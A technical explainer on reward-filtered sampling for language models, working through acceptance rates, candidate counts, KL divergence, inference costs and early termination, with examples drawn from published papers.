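# Acceptance rates and inference cost of reward-filtered sampling

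## How reward-filtered sampling works and what one candidate costs

Reward-filtered sampling controls which of a language model's outputs reach the user, without retraining the model. The system generates more than one output for the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user receives only one that clears a threshold or ranks best. Developers use the method to improve answers and to keep harmful text from users. It adds computation each time the model is used, because a rejected output takes about as much computation to generate as a released one.

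*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the best way to hack into someone's bank account and steal money. A language model picks each next token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce quite different answers. One answer opens with a refusal and a warning that this is illegal, while another starts to explain how hackers usually do it. The scoring model gives the refusal 8.19 and the explanation −0.50. A system that releases the higher-scoring answer sends the refusal and discards the explanation, after using compute to generate both.

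### The generator and the filter

The generator is the language model that writes the answers, and a candidate is any answer it writes, finished or not. Two kinds of scoring model are common.

A reward model gives an output a numerical score meant to track its quality or safety. A typical example is the reward model for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021, *WebGPT*) trained a language model on about 16,000 comparisons, in each of which a person had judged two answers to the same question. They scaled the scores so that the difference between two of them gives the log-odds that people will prefer one answer to the other. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Because only differences between scores are meaningful, a score of 3 on its own does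 not establish that an answer is good. Sun and colleagues also note that rewards vary a lot from prompt to prompt, so a fixed threshold can be easy to meet on one prompt and out of reach on another.

A safety classifier estimates the probability that a text belongs to a forbidden category, so its scores have a more absolute meaning. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one on online comments, labeling each with the fraction of annotators who had called it toxic. A score of 0.01 from such a classifier means that roughly one annotator in a hundred would be expected to call the text toxic, and does not measure how severe the toxicity is.

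A filter is a reward model or safety classifier together with the rule that decides which candidates the system may release. Because filters make mistakes, "acceptable" here means that an output meets the true standard, whatever score the filter gives it. For example, suppose 20 of 100 draws for one prompt are acceptable, and the filter passes 18 of those 20 and 4 of the 80 unacceptable ones.

- The share of acceptable outputs among draws, written p, is 20/100 = 0.20.
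- The true acceptance rate t, the share of acceptable outputs that the filter passes, is 18/20 = 0.90.
- The false acceptance rate f, the share of unacceptable outputs that it passes, is 4/80 = 0.05.
- The acceptance rate s, the share of all draws that it passes, is 22/100 = 0.22.
- The precision of accepted outputs, the share of passed outputs that are truly acceptable, is 18/22, or about 82%.

Here s and p are close only because the filter's false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel. They are guaranteed to be equal only if the filter makes no errors. The acceptance rate drives cost.

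### Threshold rejection sampling, best-of-n and the hybrid

Threshold rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time and releases the first candidate y whose score r(y) exceeds a fixed threshold τ. Best-of-n always draws n candidates, y₁, …, yₙ, and releases the one with the highest score. For a classifier that scores harm, lower is better, so threshold rejection sampling releases the first candidate that scores below τ, and best-of-n releases the lowest-scoring one. The names in the literature can be confusing because Nakano and colleagues use "rejection sampling" for what is called best-of-n here.

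On easy prompts, the choice of rule mostly affects how much compute is used, because best-of-n draws all n candidates even when the first would have been good enough. When every candidate is bad, the choice also affects what the user gets. Suppose the user asking about the bank account uses a trick that makes the generator comply every time. Four candidates score −0.5, −1.1, −1.8 and −2.4, and the threshold is 2. Best-of-4 releases the answer that scored −0.5, which is still a guide to theft. Threshold rejection sampling rejects all four and keeps drawing new candidates, and it may never stop.

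A threshold rule needs a cap on the number of candidates the system will draw for one prompt, and a plan for when none of them passes. The system can abstain, which means it releases no candidate and instead refuses, hands the request to a person or uses another model. Or it can fall back on best-of-n and release the highest-scoring candidate, even though that candidate fell below the threshold.

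The usual practical approach combines these rules by drawing samples up to the cap and stopping at the first that passes. If none passes, the system releases the best one or abstains. Two papers from late 2021 give clear early examples of the rules. In September, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind drew up to four samples, stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, and otherwise returned the least toxic of the four. They chose four "for computational reasons". In December, Nakano and colleagues used plain best-of-n with n fixed at 4, 16 or 64 answers.

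In WebGPT, people preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. Training the generator's weights with reinforcement learning against the same reward model produced answers that people preferred to those single answers only 58% of the time. Part of sampling's advantage may be specific to WebGPT. Each candidate came from a separate browsing session, so drawing 64 meant visiting far more web pages, which Nakano and colleagues suggest is one reason sampling did better.

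When no candidate meets the threshold before the cap is reached, the system can abstain or return the least bad candidate. This choice matters more for safety than the choice of cap. Welbl and colleagues returned the least bad candidate, so their threshold determined only when the system could stop early and didn't guarantee that the text reaching the user met it. If the system abstains instead, all the text it returns meets the threshold, but some requests go unanswered.

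### What one candidate uses up

*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases in generating a candidate. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first output token. In *decode*, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each with another pass through the network. Candidates for the same request share the prompt, so a well-built server can do the prefill once for all of them. It has to do the decode separately for each candidate, at least from the point where their texts diverge.

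The server keeps the key-value cache from the prefill. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When processing a later token, the model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and takes information from the corresponding values. The keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and each candidate needs its own cache for the tokens it has added.

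For example, a model might have 32 layers, each storing keys and values for 8 attention heads of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes a number. Each token then needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes of cache. A prompt of 4,000 tokens takes up about 0.52 GB, and an answer of 500 tokens about 0.066 GB. Eight candidates with separate caches would need 8 × (0.52 + 0.066), or about 4.7 GB. If they share the prompt's part of the cache, they need 0.52 + 8 × 0.066, or about 1.05 GB. An accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that runs the model) with 60 GB free for the cache would have room for about 100 candidates without sharing and about 900 with it, if no other user needed the chip. Fewer candidates would fit if the answers were longer.

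### Drawing in parallel or one after another

Generating eight candidates takes about eight times the decoding arithmetic of generating one, but it need not take eight times as long if the server generates them in parallel. To produce each token, the accelerator has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and with only a few texts in progress, this takes longer than the arithmetic. The same fetch can serve all eight candidates. Sun and colleagues point out that small batches leave part of the chip's computing capacity unused, so the waiting time of best-of-n barely depends on n until n exceeds the largest batch that one accelerator can hold. For larger n, the operator needs more accelerators. Sun and colleagues put practical values of n at 4 to 128. Matching the best training-based methods may take values of n from 1,000 to 60,000, which would require dozens if not hundreds of accelerators.

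A busy server reaches the limit much sooner than a quiet one because other users' requests fill the idle capacity that parallel candidates would otherwise use. Jeong and colleagues measured this on a single A100 GPU with a 3-billion-parameter generator, using a scheme that starts extending candidates before their scores are in. At a nominal four candidates per request, the scheme raised the number in progress at any time from about three per request to about six. The extra candidates cut the time per output token when few requests shared the GPU, but increased it beyond eight simultaneous requests.

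When candidates are drawn in parallel, best-of-n also cannot select one until the longest is finished, because the ranking is not final until every candidate has been scored.

Drawing candidates one after another can save computation but may take longer than drawing them in parallel. Suppose the generator writes 50 tokens a second and answers run to 500 tokens, so one candidate takes 10 seconds. With a cap of eight, parallel drawing takes about 10 seconds and always generates all eight candidates. Sequential drawing that stops at the first pass takes anywhere from 10 seconds for one candidate to 80 seconds for all eight. A system can also draw in waves of four, for example, which limits the worst case to 20 seconds and wastes at most three candidates. Which of these makes sense depends on how often candidates pass. Sequential drawing saves computation only under a threshold rule, because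 plain best-of-n needs all n scores.

### The cost of a scoring call

Scoring a candidate usually takes less compute than generating it, because a reward model that returns a single number doesn't generate text. Jeong and colleagues describe the scoring in their system as a prefill-only job, a single pass over existing text. But the scorer is a different network from the generator and can't use the generator's key-value cache, so it has to process the prompt and the candidate from scratch.

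Some scorers are as large as the generator or larger. Nakano and colleagues used reward models the same size as their generators, so the 175-billion-parameter WebGPT had a 175-billion-parameter scorer. Jeong and colleagues pair a 3-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter scorer. With pairings like these, scoring adds noticeably to the compute each candidate requires, particularly when prompts are long and answers are short.

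Scorers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict also have to decode tokens. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) measured the added time for guard models, which are safety classifiers built from language models. The main models had 8 billion parameters and ran on eight A100 GPUs. Without reasoning, they took an average of 0.019 seconds per text. Full reasoning, about 300 tokens on average, added 170.7%, bringing the time to about 0.051 seconds. Reasoning limited to one sentence, about 15 tokens, added 34.9%, bringing it to about 0.026 seconds. These are averages over many texts processed in dynamic batches, so they measure throughput, and a single call would take longer.

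The extra reasoning time improved results only slightly on standard safety tests. Sreedhar and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed harm and false alarms. The comparable model without reasoning scored 0.832, and the full-reasoning and one-sentence versions both scored 0.841. The differences were larger under custom safety policies that were not used in training, where the scores were 0.845 without reasoning, 0.854 with one sentence and 0.878 with full reasoning. An operator with a fixed, ordinary policy therefore has little reason to use long reasoning in the filter, though it may be worth the extra time for an operator who writes unusual rules.

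### A worked bill

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic recommends for jobs such as classification, was listed at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. The dollar estimate below uses Opus 5.5 as the generator and Haiku 5.5 as the safety classifier. It assumes a 4,000-token prompt, a 500-token answer, a 500-token written safety policy for the classifier to read, and a 10-token verdict.

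| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generator reads the prompt | 4,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 | $0.016000 |
| Generator writes the answer | 500 × $20 / 1,000,000 | $0.010000 |
| Classifier reads policy, prompt and answer | 5,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 | $0.000500 |
| Classifier writes the verdict | 10 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 | $0.000005 |
| One scored candidate | sum | $0.026505 |

The check adds about 2% to the $0.026 price of an unfiltered answer, bringing each candidate to $0.026505. Eight candidates cost 8 × $0.026505 = $0.212, a little over eight times the price of one unfiltered answer.

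Prompt caching, the commercial form of sharing the prompt's key-value cache, lowers the cost of every candidate after the first. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store an Opus 5.5 prompt for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back. The first candidate then costs $0.020 for the stored prompt, $0.010 for the answer and $0.000505 for the check, or $0.030505 in total. Each later candidate costs $0.0008 + $0.010 + $0.000505 = $0.011305. Eight candidates cost $0.030505 + 7 × $0.011305 = $0.110, about 4.2 times the unfiltered price.

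The low rate applies only when a request finds the prompt already stored, so eight requests sent at the same instant may not get it. The system would have to send one first and the others afterward. Storing the prompt also costs $0.004 more than plain reading, while each later draw saves $0.0152, so caching saves money only if the system makes more than about 0.26 further draws per request on average. If the first candidate nearly always passes, caching is better left off unless other requests reuse the same text.

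OpenAI's prices lead to the same proportions. In its *Flagship models* price list, also from November 2026, the rates for input, output, short-term cache storage and cached input are exactly half those of Opus 5.5 for GPT-6.2 Sol and exactly double for GPT-6.2 Astra. With caching, the generator's part of the cost of eight candidates is $0.1056 on Opus 5.5, $0.0528 on Sol and $0.2112 on Astra.

The assumptions about the candidate affect cost more than the choice of vendor, and reasoning matters most. OpenAI says in its enterprise rate card that higher reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens. If the generator writes 2,500 tokens of reasoning before its 500-token answer, and the provider bills them as output, the output cost of each candidate rises from $0.01 to $0.06. The unfiltered answer then costs $0.076, and eight candidates with caching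 cost $0.51, or 6.7 times as much, because caching doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens. Tools also add to the cost. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search costs as much as generating the 500-token answer, and a WebGPT-style system would run new searches for every candidate.

A stronger scorer also increases scoring's share of the total cost. With Opus 5.5 as the judge and no caching of the judge's input, one check costs 5,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 + 10 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.0202. This is nearly twice the $0.0108 it costs to generate each later candidate with caching. The total for eight candidates rises to $0.267, about ten times the price of an unfiltered answer.

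A faster model mode can also recover some of the time lost by drawing candidates in sequence. Anthropic offers Opus 5.5 in a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the output speed at double the price. In the earlier illustration of 10 seconds per candidate, two fast draws in sequence would take 8 seconds at best and cost $0.083 with caching and the Haiku checks. Eight ordinary draws in parallel take about 10 seconds and cost $0.212 without caching. If the system needs all eight fast draws, they take at least 32 seconds and cost $0.215.

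## How the acceptance rate sets the number of candidates

The acceptance rate s determines how many candidates a request needs. The calculations in this section assume that the filter makes no errors, so s equals p, the share of acceptable outputs. They also assume that draws for the same prompt are independent, which is reasonable when the generator samples each candidate afresh. This second assumption fails at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness from sampling, so every draw gives nearly the same text.

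### Mean draws, reliability and caps

Suppose the system draws candidates until one passes, and let E be the mean number of draws. The first draw passes with probability s. If it fails, the mean number of further draws is still E. So E = 1 + (1 − s)E, which gives E = 1/s.

The probability that all n draws fail is (1 − s)^n, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − s)^n. For 99% reliability, (1 − s)^n can be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(1 − s), rounded up.

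| Acceptance rate s | Mean draws, 1/s | Draws for a 99% chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

When the acceptance rate s is small, a 99% chance of getting at least one pass takes about 4.6 times the mean number of draws. A system that stops at the mean will often have no passing candidate. At s = 0.01, for example, the mean is 100 draws, and the chance that none of them passes is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

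Acceptance rates near the bottom of the table occur in practice. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports a test in which outputs had to obey a formal grammar. On each benchmark, fewer than 1% of 500 attempts were valid, which implies a mean of more than 100 draws per valid output.

With a cap of n, the system makes its first draw for certain, its second only if the first failed, and draw number k + 1 only if the first k all failed, which has probability (1 − s)^k. Adding these probabilities from k = 0 to n − 1 gives the mean number of draws under the cap:

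(1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

For example, with s = 0.1 and a cap of 44 candidates, 0.9^44 = 0.0097, so sequential drawing uses (1 − 0.0097)/0.1 = 9.9 draws on average, while best-of-44 always uses 44. Both have a 99% chance of finding an acceptable candidate. At the cached Opus 5.5 prices worked out earlier ($0.030505 for the first candidate and $0.011305 for each later one), sequential drawing costs an average of $0.030505 + 8.9 × $0.011305 = $0.13 per request, and best-of-44 costs $0.030505 + 43 × $0.011305 = $0.52. An unfiltered answer costs $0.026.

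The system that draws fewer candidates is much slower because it draws them in sequence. At 10 seconds per candidate, an average of 9.9 draws takes 99 seconds, and an unlucky request that needs 44 draws takes 440 seconds. The system can instead draw candidates in waves of eight, with each wave generated in parallel. A wave contains a pass with probability 1 − 0.9^8 = 0.57, so with a cap of six waves the system needs about 1.74 waves on average, or 14 draws and 17 seconds. Compared with drawing in sequence, this adds about four candidates per request but cuts the average wait by more than 80%.

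### Why strong reward tilting makes s tiny

A threshold treats all passing candidates alike. Some methods instead use exponential tilting, which aims to produce each output y with a probability proportional to the generator's probability for y times exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward. A smaller β, again called a temperature, gives the reward more influence. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, explain that this target is popular because it maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the generator.

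Rejection sampling can match this target exactly. The system draws a candidate and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. It always accepts a candidate with the maximum reward. When β = 1, it accepts a candidate that scores 5 units lower with probability e^−5, about 1 in 148. When β = 0.5, that probability is e^−10, about 1 in 22,000.

The acceptance rate is the average of these probabilities over all the candidates the generator might produce. Suppose 90% of candidates score 5 units below the maximum and 10% score 2 units below.

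- At β = 1, s = 0.9 × e^−5 + 0.1 × e^−2 = 0.0061 + 0.0135 = 0.0196, or 51 draws on average.
- At β = 0.5, s = 0.9 × e^−10 + 0.1 × e^−4 = 0.00004 + 0.00183 = 0.00187, or 534 draws on average.

Halving β multiplies the cost by more than ten here, even though one candidate in ten is fairly good.

In practice the system rarely knows r_max and has to use a safe upper limit. If that limit is 3 units too high at β = 1, every acceptance probability shrinks by a factor of e^3, so the system needs about 20 times as many draws to produce the same output distribution. Madhow and colleagues conclude that strong tilting by plain rejection sampling is computationally infeasible. Their method applies the acceptance test at each step of generation and learns a smaller upper limit that depends on the text or image so far, which introduces a small error in the output distribution. In a two-dimensional toy problem,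 it came close to the results of exact rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer queries to the generator. On a language model that fills in text over many steps instead of writing from left to right, it needed only 20–40% fewer queries than best-of-n for a fixed prompt.

A threshold avoids the problem of the unknown maximum, because s is then the share of candidates that score above the threshold. A high threshold still makes s small.

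### How far filtering moves the output distribution

The acceptance rate also measures how much the filter changes the generator's output. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the filtered system's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability with the filter divided by its probability without it.

An error-free threshold filter removes the failing outputs and multiplies the probability of every passing output by 1/s, where s is the acceptance rate, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the generator is therefore ln(1/s), which is 0.69 at s = 0.5, 2.30 at s = 0.1 and 6.91 at s = 0.001. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves this and states that no other distribution made up only of passing outputs has a smaller KL divergence from the generator.

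The mean number of draws, 1/s, is therefore e raised to the KL divergence, and each additional unit of divergence multiplies that number by about 2.7. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) makes the same point about systems that accept or reject one token at a time. Those systems can exclude each rejected token from later draws, so they never have to check more tokens than the vocabulary contains. Excluding rejected answers doesn't help filters on whole answers in the same way, because there are far too many possible 500-token answers.

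The corresponding formula for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, although researchers often treat it as the exact value. For example, if the generator has only one possible answer to a prompt, best-of-n changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero whatever n is.

For n = 10, the bound is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40. A threshold rule with s = 0.1 also uses 10 draws on average, but its divergence is 2.30. The divergence is higher because the threshold rule accepts only candidates from the top tenth, while best-of-10 returns a worse candidate when none of its ten draws is that good, which happens 0.9^10 = 35% of the time.

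These divergences describe whole answers, and averaging them over the tokens of a long answer can make them look misleadingly negligible. A common measure of a language model is its loss per token, the average negative log-probability it assigns to each token of a test text. Welbl and colleagues bounded how much filtering can raise this loss. Their version of threshold rejection sampling accepts a text that fails the filter with a small probability ε, which prevents an endless loop. Every text's probability is then at least ε times its original value, so the loss per token on a text of N tokens rises by at most ln(1/ε)/N. For ε = 10^−8 and N = 500, this bound is 18.4/500 = 0.037, which is small compared with their generator's loss of 2.40 on its validation data.

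The ε in this bound is the lowest acceptance probability of any text, not the average acceptance rate s. Replacing ε with s gives a different quantity, ln(1/s)/N, which is roughly how much the loss per token *falls* on a text that passes, because the filter makes such texts about 1/s times more likely. With s = 0.01 and N = 500, this decrease is 4.6/500 ≈ 0.009.

Neither number is a good measure of what users lose. Welbl and colleagues give the example of a biased classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors as toxic. A system using it would almost never release such a text, yet its loss per token could rise only slightly. On sentences about actors and ethnic groups, they found that best-of-4 filtering added at most 0.09 to 0.13 to the loss per token for every group, and they warn against reading this as evidence that the filter treats the groups fairly. They also note that with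 ε = 10^−8, some prompts may need 10^8 generations before the system accepts anything.

### Why averages mislead

The acceptance rate s, treated so far as a single number, varies by prompt. Taking the reciprocal of the average acceptance rate over all traffic can therefore greatly underestimate the average number of candidates needed per prompt.

Suppose 90% of prompts have an acceptance rate of s = 0.9 and 10% have s = 0.001. The mean number of draws per prompt is 0.9 × (1/0.9) + 0.1 × (1/0.001) = 1 + 100 = 101, and the hard prompts account for 99% of the draws. Using the mean acceptance rate, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.81, would give an estimate of only 1/0.81 = 1.2 draws per prompt.

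With a cap of 10, an easy prompt uses 1.11 draws on average and a hard one (1 − 0.999^10)/0.001 = 9.96. The overall mean is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 9.96 = 2.0. Nearly all the easy prompts get an answer, but 0.999^10 = 99% of the hard ones don't, so 9.9% of all prompts go unanswered. The same calculation for other caps gives:

| Cap | Mean draws per prompt | Prompts left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 19.0% |
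| 3 | 1.3 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 9.9% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 64.2 | 3.7% |
| None | 101 | 0% |

A cap of 3 candidates per prompt provides almost all the benefit. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 takes five times as much compute and produces answers for less than one more prompt in a hundred.

The figure of 1.2 draws is the number of draws per *answered* prompt when every prompt gets one draw and the system abstains if that draw is rejected. It isn't the number of draws needed to answer every prompt.

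Real data show the same pattern. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) sampled 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for each of 128 problems from the MATH dataset. It counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, which assumes an error-free filter. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalyzed these samples. Averaged across problems, 27% of the model's answers are right. If every problem were equally hard, ten draws would solve 1 − 0.73^10 = 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, ten draws would solve only 61%. The difference comes from 44 problems that the model almost never solves. If it solved all the others, it would reach 84/128 = 66%.

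Brown and colleagues report that the share of problems solved rises to 82.9% with 100 draws and 98.44% with 10,000. At 10,000 draws, 126 of the 128 problems had been solved and two still had no right answer. Those two alone used 20,000 draws, or 156 per problem when spread over the whole set, while the average acceptance rate of 27% suggests a mean of only 1/0.27 = 3.7 draws per problem.

Giving the hard prompts to another model of similar strength may not help much either. Iyengar finds that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, and that both models solve 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Splitting the draws between the two models added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent. The pattern also extends beyond small models and math. In SWE-bench Verified, which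 tests whether agents can fix real software issues, 26 of the 500 issues were not resolved by any of 175 submitted systems.

Comparable measurements for safety filters are harder to find, but Welbl and colleagues provide an indirect one. They used their filter, with its cap of four candidates, to generate 25 continuations for each prompt, then checked them with a separate toxicity classifier. At least one continuation was toxic for 31% of toxic prompts and 5% of non-toxic ones. This gap is consistent with the filter accepting a much smaller share of candidates on toxic prompts, though errors by either classifier could account for part of it.

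### When the mean cost is infinite

The mean number of candidates in the two-group example is large but finite. If acceptance rates spread continuously toward zero, the mean can be infinite even when a typical prompt is easy.

If s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across prompts, the average acceptance rate is 50%, but the mean number of draws is infinite. Prompts with s between 0.1 and 1 contribute ln 10 = 2.3 draws to the mean. Prompts with s between 0.01 and 0.1 are a tenth as common, but each needs about ten times as many draws, so they also contribute 2.3. Each further tenfold decrease in s adds the same amount.

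The uniform distribution is a special case of the beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. Near zero, the beta density is proportional to s^(a−1), so the parameter a controls how many prompts have very low acceptance rates. The mean number of draws is finite only if a is greater than 1, so it is infinite in the uniform case, where a = 1. When a is less than 1, each further tenfold decrease in the acceptance rate adds more to the mean than the one before.

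Fitted values are well below 1. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted beta distributions to Brown and colleagues' results on several math and coding tasks and found a typical value of about 0.35. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, measured 0.34 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. They describe values below 1 as more common for language models.

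In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show that for a single problem with success rate s per draw, the chance of no success after n draws shrinks exponentially, as (1 − s)^n. They confirmed this for individual problems on MATH. Averaged over all problems, however, the chance of no success shrinks only as a power of n, because problems with very low s stay unsolved the longest. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in this average implies that the distribution of s follows a power law near zero.

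An example is a beta distribution with a = 0.35 and a second parameter of 2, the low end of the range Levi reports. The mean acceptance rate is 0.35/2.35 = 15%, and its reciprocal gives an estimate of 6.7 draws per prompt. With a cap of 10 draws, the actual average is 6.8, and 51% of prompts go unanswered. With a cap of 100, the average is 35 draws and 24% go unanswered, and with a cap of 1,000, it is 163 draws and 11%. Each tenfold increase in the cap multiplies the average number of draws by about five and roughly halves the number of unanswered prompts.

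An infinite mean shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends on the shape of the curve at acceptance rates too low for anyone to have measured. Any finite set of prompts that the model can solve at all has a finite mean. In practice, if the number of candidates per prompt isn't capped, the measured average won't settle as the operator adds prompts, because occasionally a new prompt needs more candidates than all the earlier ones combined.

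Because s varies between prompts, ten failures in a row are evidence that a prompt is hard, and they lower the estimated probability that the eleventh draw passes. If s were already known, the failures would not change that probability. In the beta example, the first draw passes with probability 0.35/2.35 = 15%. After ten failures the probability for the next draw is 0.35/12.35 = 2.8%, and after a hundred it is 0.35/102.35 = 0.3%.

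Meir and colleagues build on this by comparing two methods. The first works on each problem until it is solved. The second gives every unsolved problem one attempt, drops the solved ones and repeats. They prove that the second method solves more problems for any given number of attempts, and that its mean number of attempts per solved problem stays finite in a large pool even when a is below 1. On a set of grade-school math problems, one round of the second method with the smaller Llama model solved 81%, while the first method solved 34% with the same number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller test with real software issues, the second method reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

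Moving unanswered prompts to the back of the queue suits an operator who has a large batch and doesn't mind which prompts get answered first. A live chat service can't do this many times while a user waits. It can instead set a low cap on the number of candidates and abstain if none is accepted. Choosing that cap is an optimal stopping problem.

Sequential drawing also saves less on hard prompts. In the illustration with s = 0.1 and a cap of 44, stopping at the first pass cut the number of draws by 77%. Iyengar's simulations used measured acceptance rates on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Stopping at the first accepted candidate saved only 5% at the smallest budget and 25% at the largest, with about the same success as always using the full budget. Most of the problems were never solved by any generator, so they had no early pass to stop at.

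### Estimating s from a pilot

An operator can estimate these rates before deployment by drawing B candidates for each prompt in a sample and recording how many pass. The operator needs to keep a separate count for each prompt, because pooling the counts gives only the average, which was misleading in the examples above.

If c of B draws pass, c/B is the natural estimate of s for that prompt. Putting it into 1 − (1 − s)^n to predict the success of a cap of n gives a biased answer when B is small. Brown and colleagues use a standard correction, which asks what share of all possible sets of n draws from the pilot would contain at least one pass:

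1 − C(B − c, n) / C(B, n)

Here C(B, n) is the number of ways to choose n draws out of B. If one of ten draws passed and the planned cap is 5 draws, the corrected estimate is 1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 126/252 = 50%, while the simple formula gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%. The average of the corrected estimates over all pilot prompts predicts the share of traffic that the system will answer.

Many prompts in a pilot will have no passes, even though s may be above zero. The largest s that would produce B failures in a row at least 5% of the time solves (1 − s)^B = 0.05, and is about 3/B when B is large. With 32 draws and no pass, s could be as high as 8.9%. With 100 draws, the limit is 3.0%. Showing with 95% confidence that s is below 0.1% takes 2,995 failures in a row.

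A pilot of 32 draws can't distinguish an acceptance rate of s = 0.001 from s = 0. How much this matters depends on the operator's cap. Under a cap of 10, the two rates hardly differ, because the system almost always uses all ten draws and abstains. Under a cap of 1,000, a prompt with s = 0.001 would get an answer 63% of the time. A pilot is therefore a good guide only to caps up to about its own size.

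Going further requires an assumption about how s is distributed among the prompts with no passes. Iyengar fits a beta distribution to the counts from pilots of 8 to 64 draws per problem, optionally adding a separate group of problems that the generator can never solve. Schaeffer and colleagues choose a distribution whose share of problems with s below 1/B matches the share that had no success in B draws. On synthetic data with a known answer, their method estimated the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the average success rate. The advantage is less clear on real data. When Iyengar used pilots of 32 draws to predict coverage on MATH and CodeContests at up to 8,192 draws, the beta fit was off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for a simple power-law curve.

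Meir and colleagues estimate how heavy the hard tail is with a method that takes less compute. The operator draws one sample for each prompt, removes the prompts that passed, and repeats with the rest. For each round, the operator divides the number of prompts at the start of the round by the number that passed during it. This ratio, plotted against the round number, soon follows a straight line with slope 1/a. On HumanEval, 15 rounds were enough to estimate a as 0.34, the same value they obtained from the full data.

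The number of prompts matters as much as the number of draws per prompt. If 1% of traffic consists of very hard prompts, a pilot with 20 prompts has a 0.99^20 = 82% chance of containing none of them, however many candidates it draws. By the same 3/B rule, if a random sample of 300 prompts contains no hard ones, we can be 95% confident that they make up less than about 1% of traffic. Ordinary prompts also vary a good deal. When Iyengar split the 140 CodeContests problems into random halves, the true success rates of the two halves differed by up to 3 to 8 percentage points.

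A pilot is cheap compared with the mistakes it can prevent. At the cached prices used above, 32 candidates for one prompt cost $0.030505 + 31 × $0.011305 = $0.38, so a pilot with 300 prompts costs about $114. The operator has to repeat it after changing the generator, the sampling temperature or the threshold, because each one affects s. A pilot on a random sample of past traffic also can't measure the acceptance rate on prompts users haven't sent yet, including those written to make the generator fail.

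## Stopping weak candidates before they are finished

When only one candidate in a hundred passes, the other 99 each take about as much compute to generate as the one that reaches the user, because the filter scores only complete candidates. Early termination means scoring a candidate before it is finished and stopping generation if the score is low. This reduces the compute used on failed candidates, but it doesn't make acceptable ones more common. It works only if the score of an unfinished text predicts the score of the finished one.

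### How well partial scores predict final scores

The prediction holds in the bank-account example from Sun and colleagues. The reward model scored the partial refusal 2.92 and the partial explanation −1.88. The finished answers ranked the same way, so stopping the explanation at that point would not have discarded the higher-scoring answer.

A partial answer's score can be a poor predictor of the final score if the generator changes course after the check. Reward models add further error because developers usually train them on complete answers. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measured the combined effect on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, by scoring answers after each fixed-size block of tokens. The Pearson correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The share of answer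 pairs that both scores put in the same order rose from about 71% to about 92% (Kendall's τ of 0.42 and 0.84). The early figures matter more for reducing computation, because stopping a candidate late saves little.

A system that keeps very few candidates can discard the best one even when partial scores correlate fairly well with final scores. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested this on language models that fill in a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Keeping only the top-scoring partial text produced at least one right answer among the final eight on 67.3% of problems, 13.75 percentage points less than generating eight candidates independently. Resampling partial texts according to their scores recovered 10.59 of those points.

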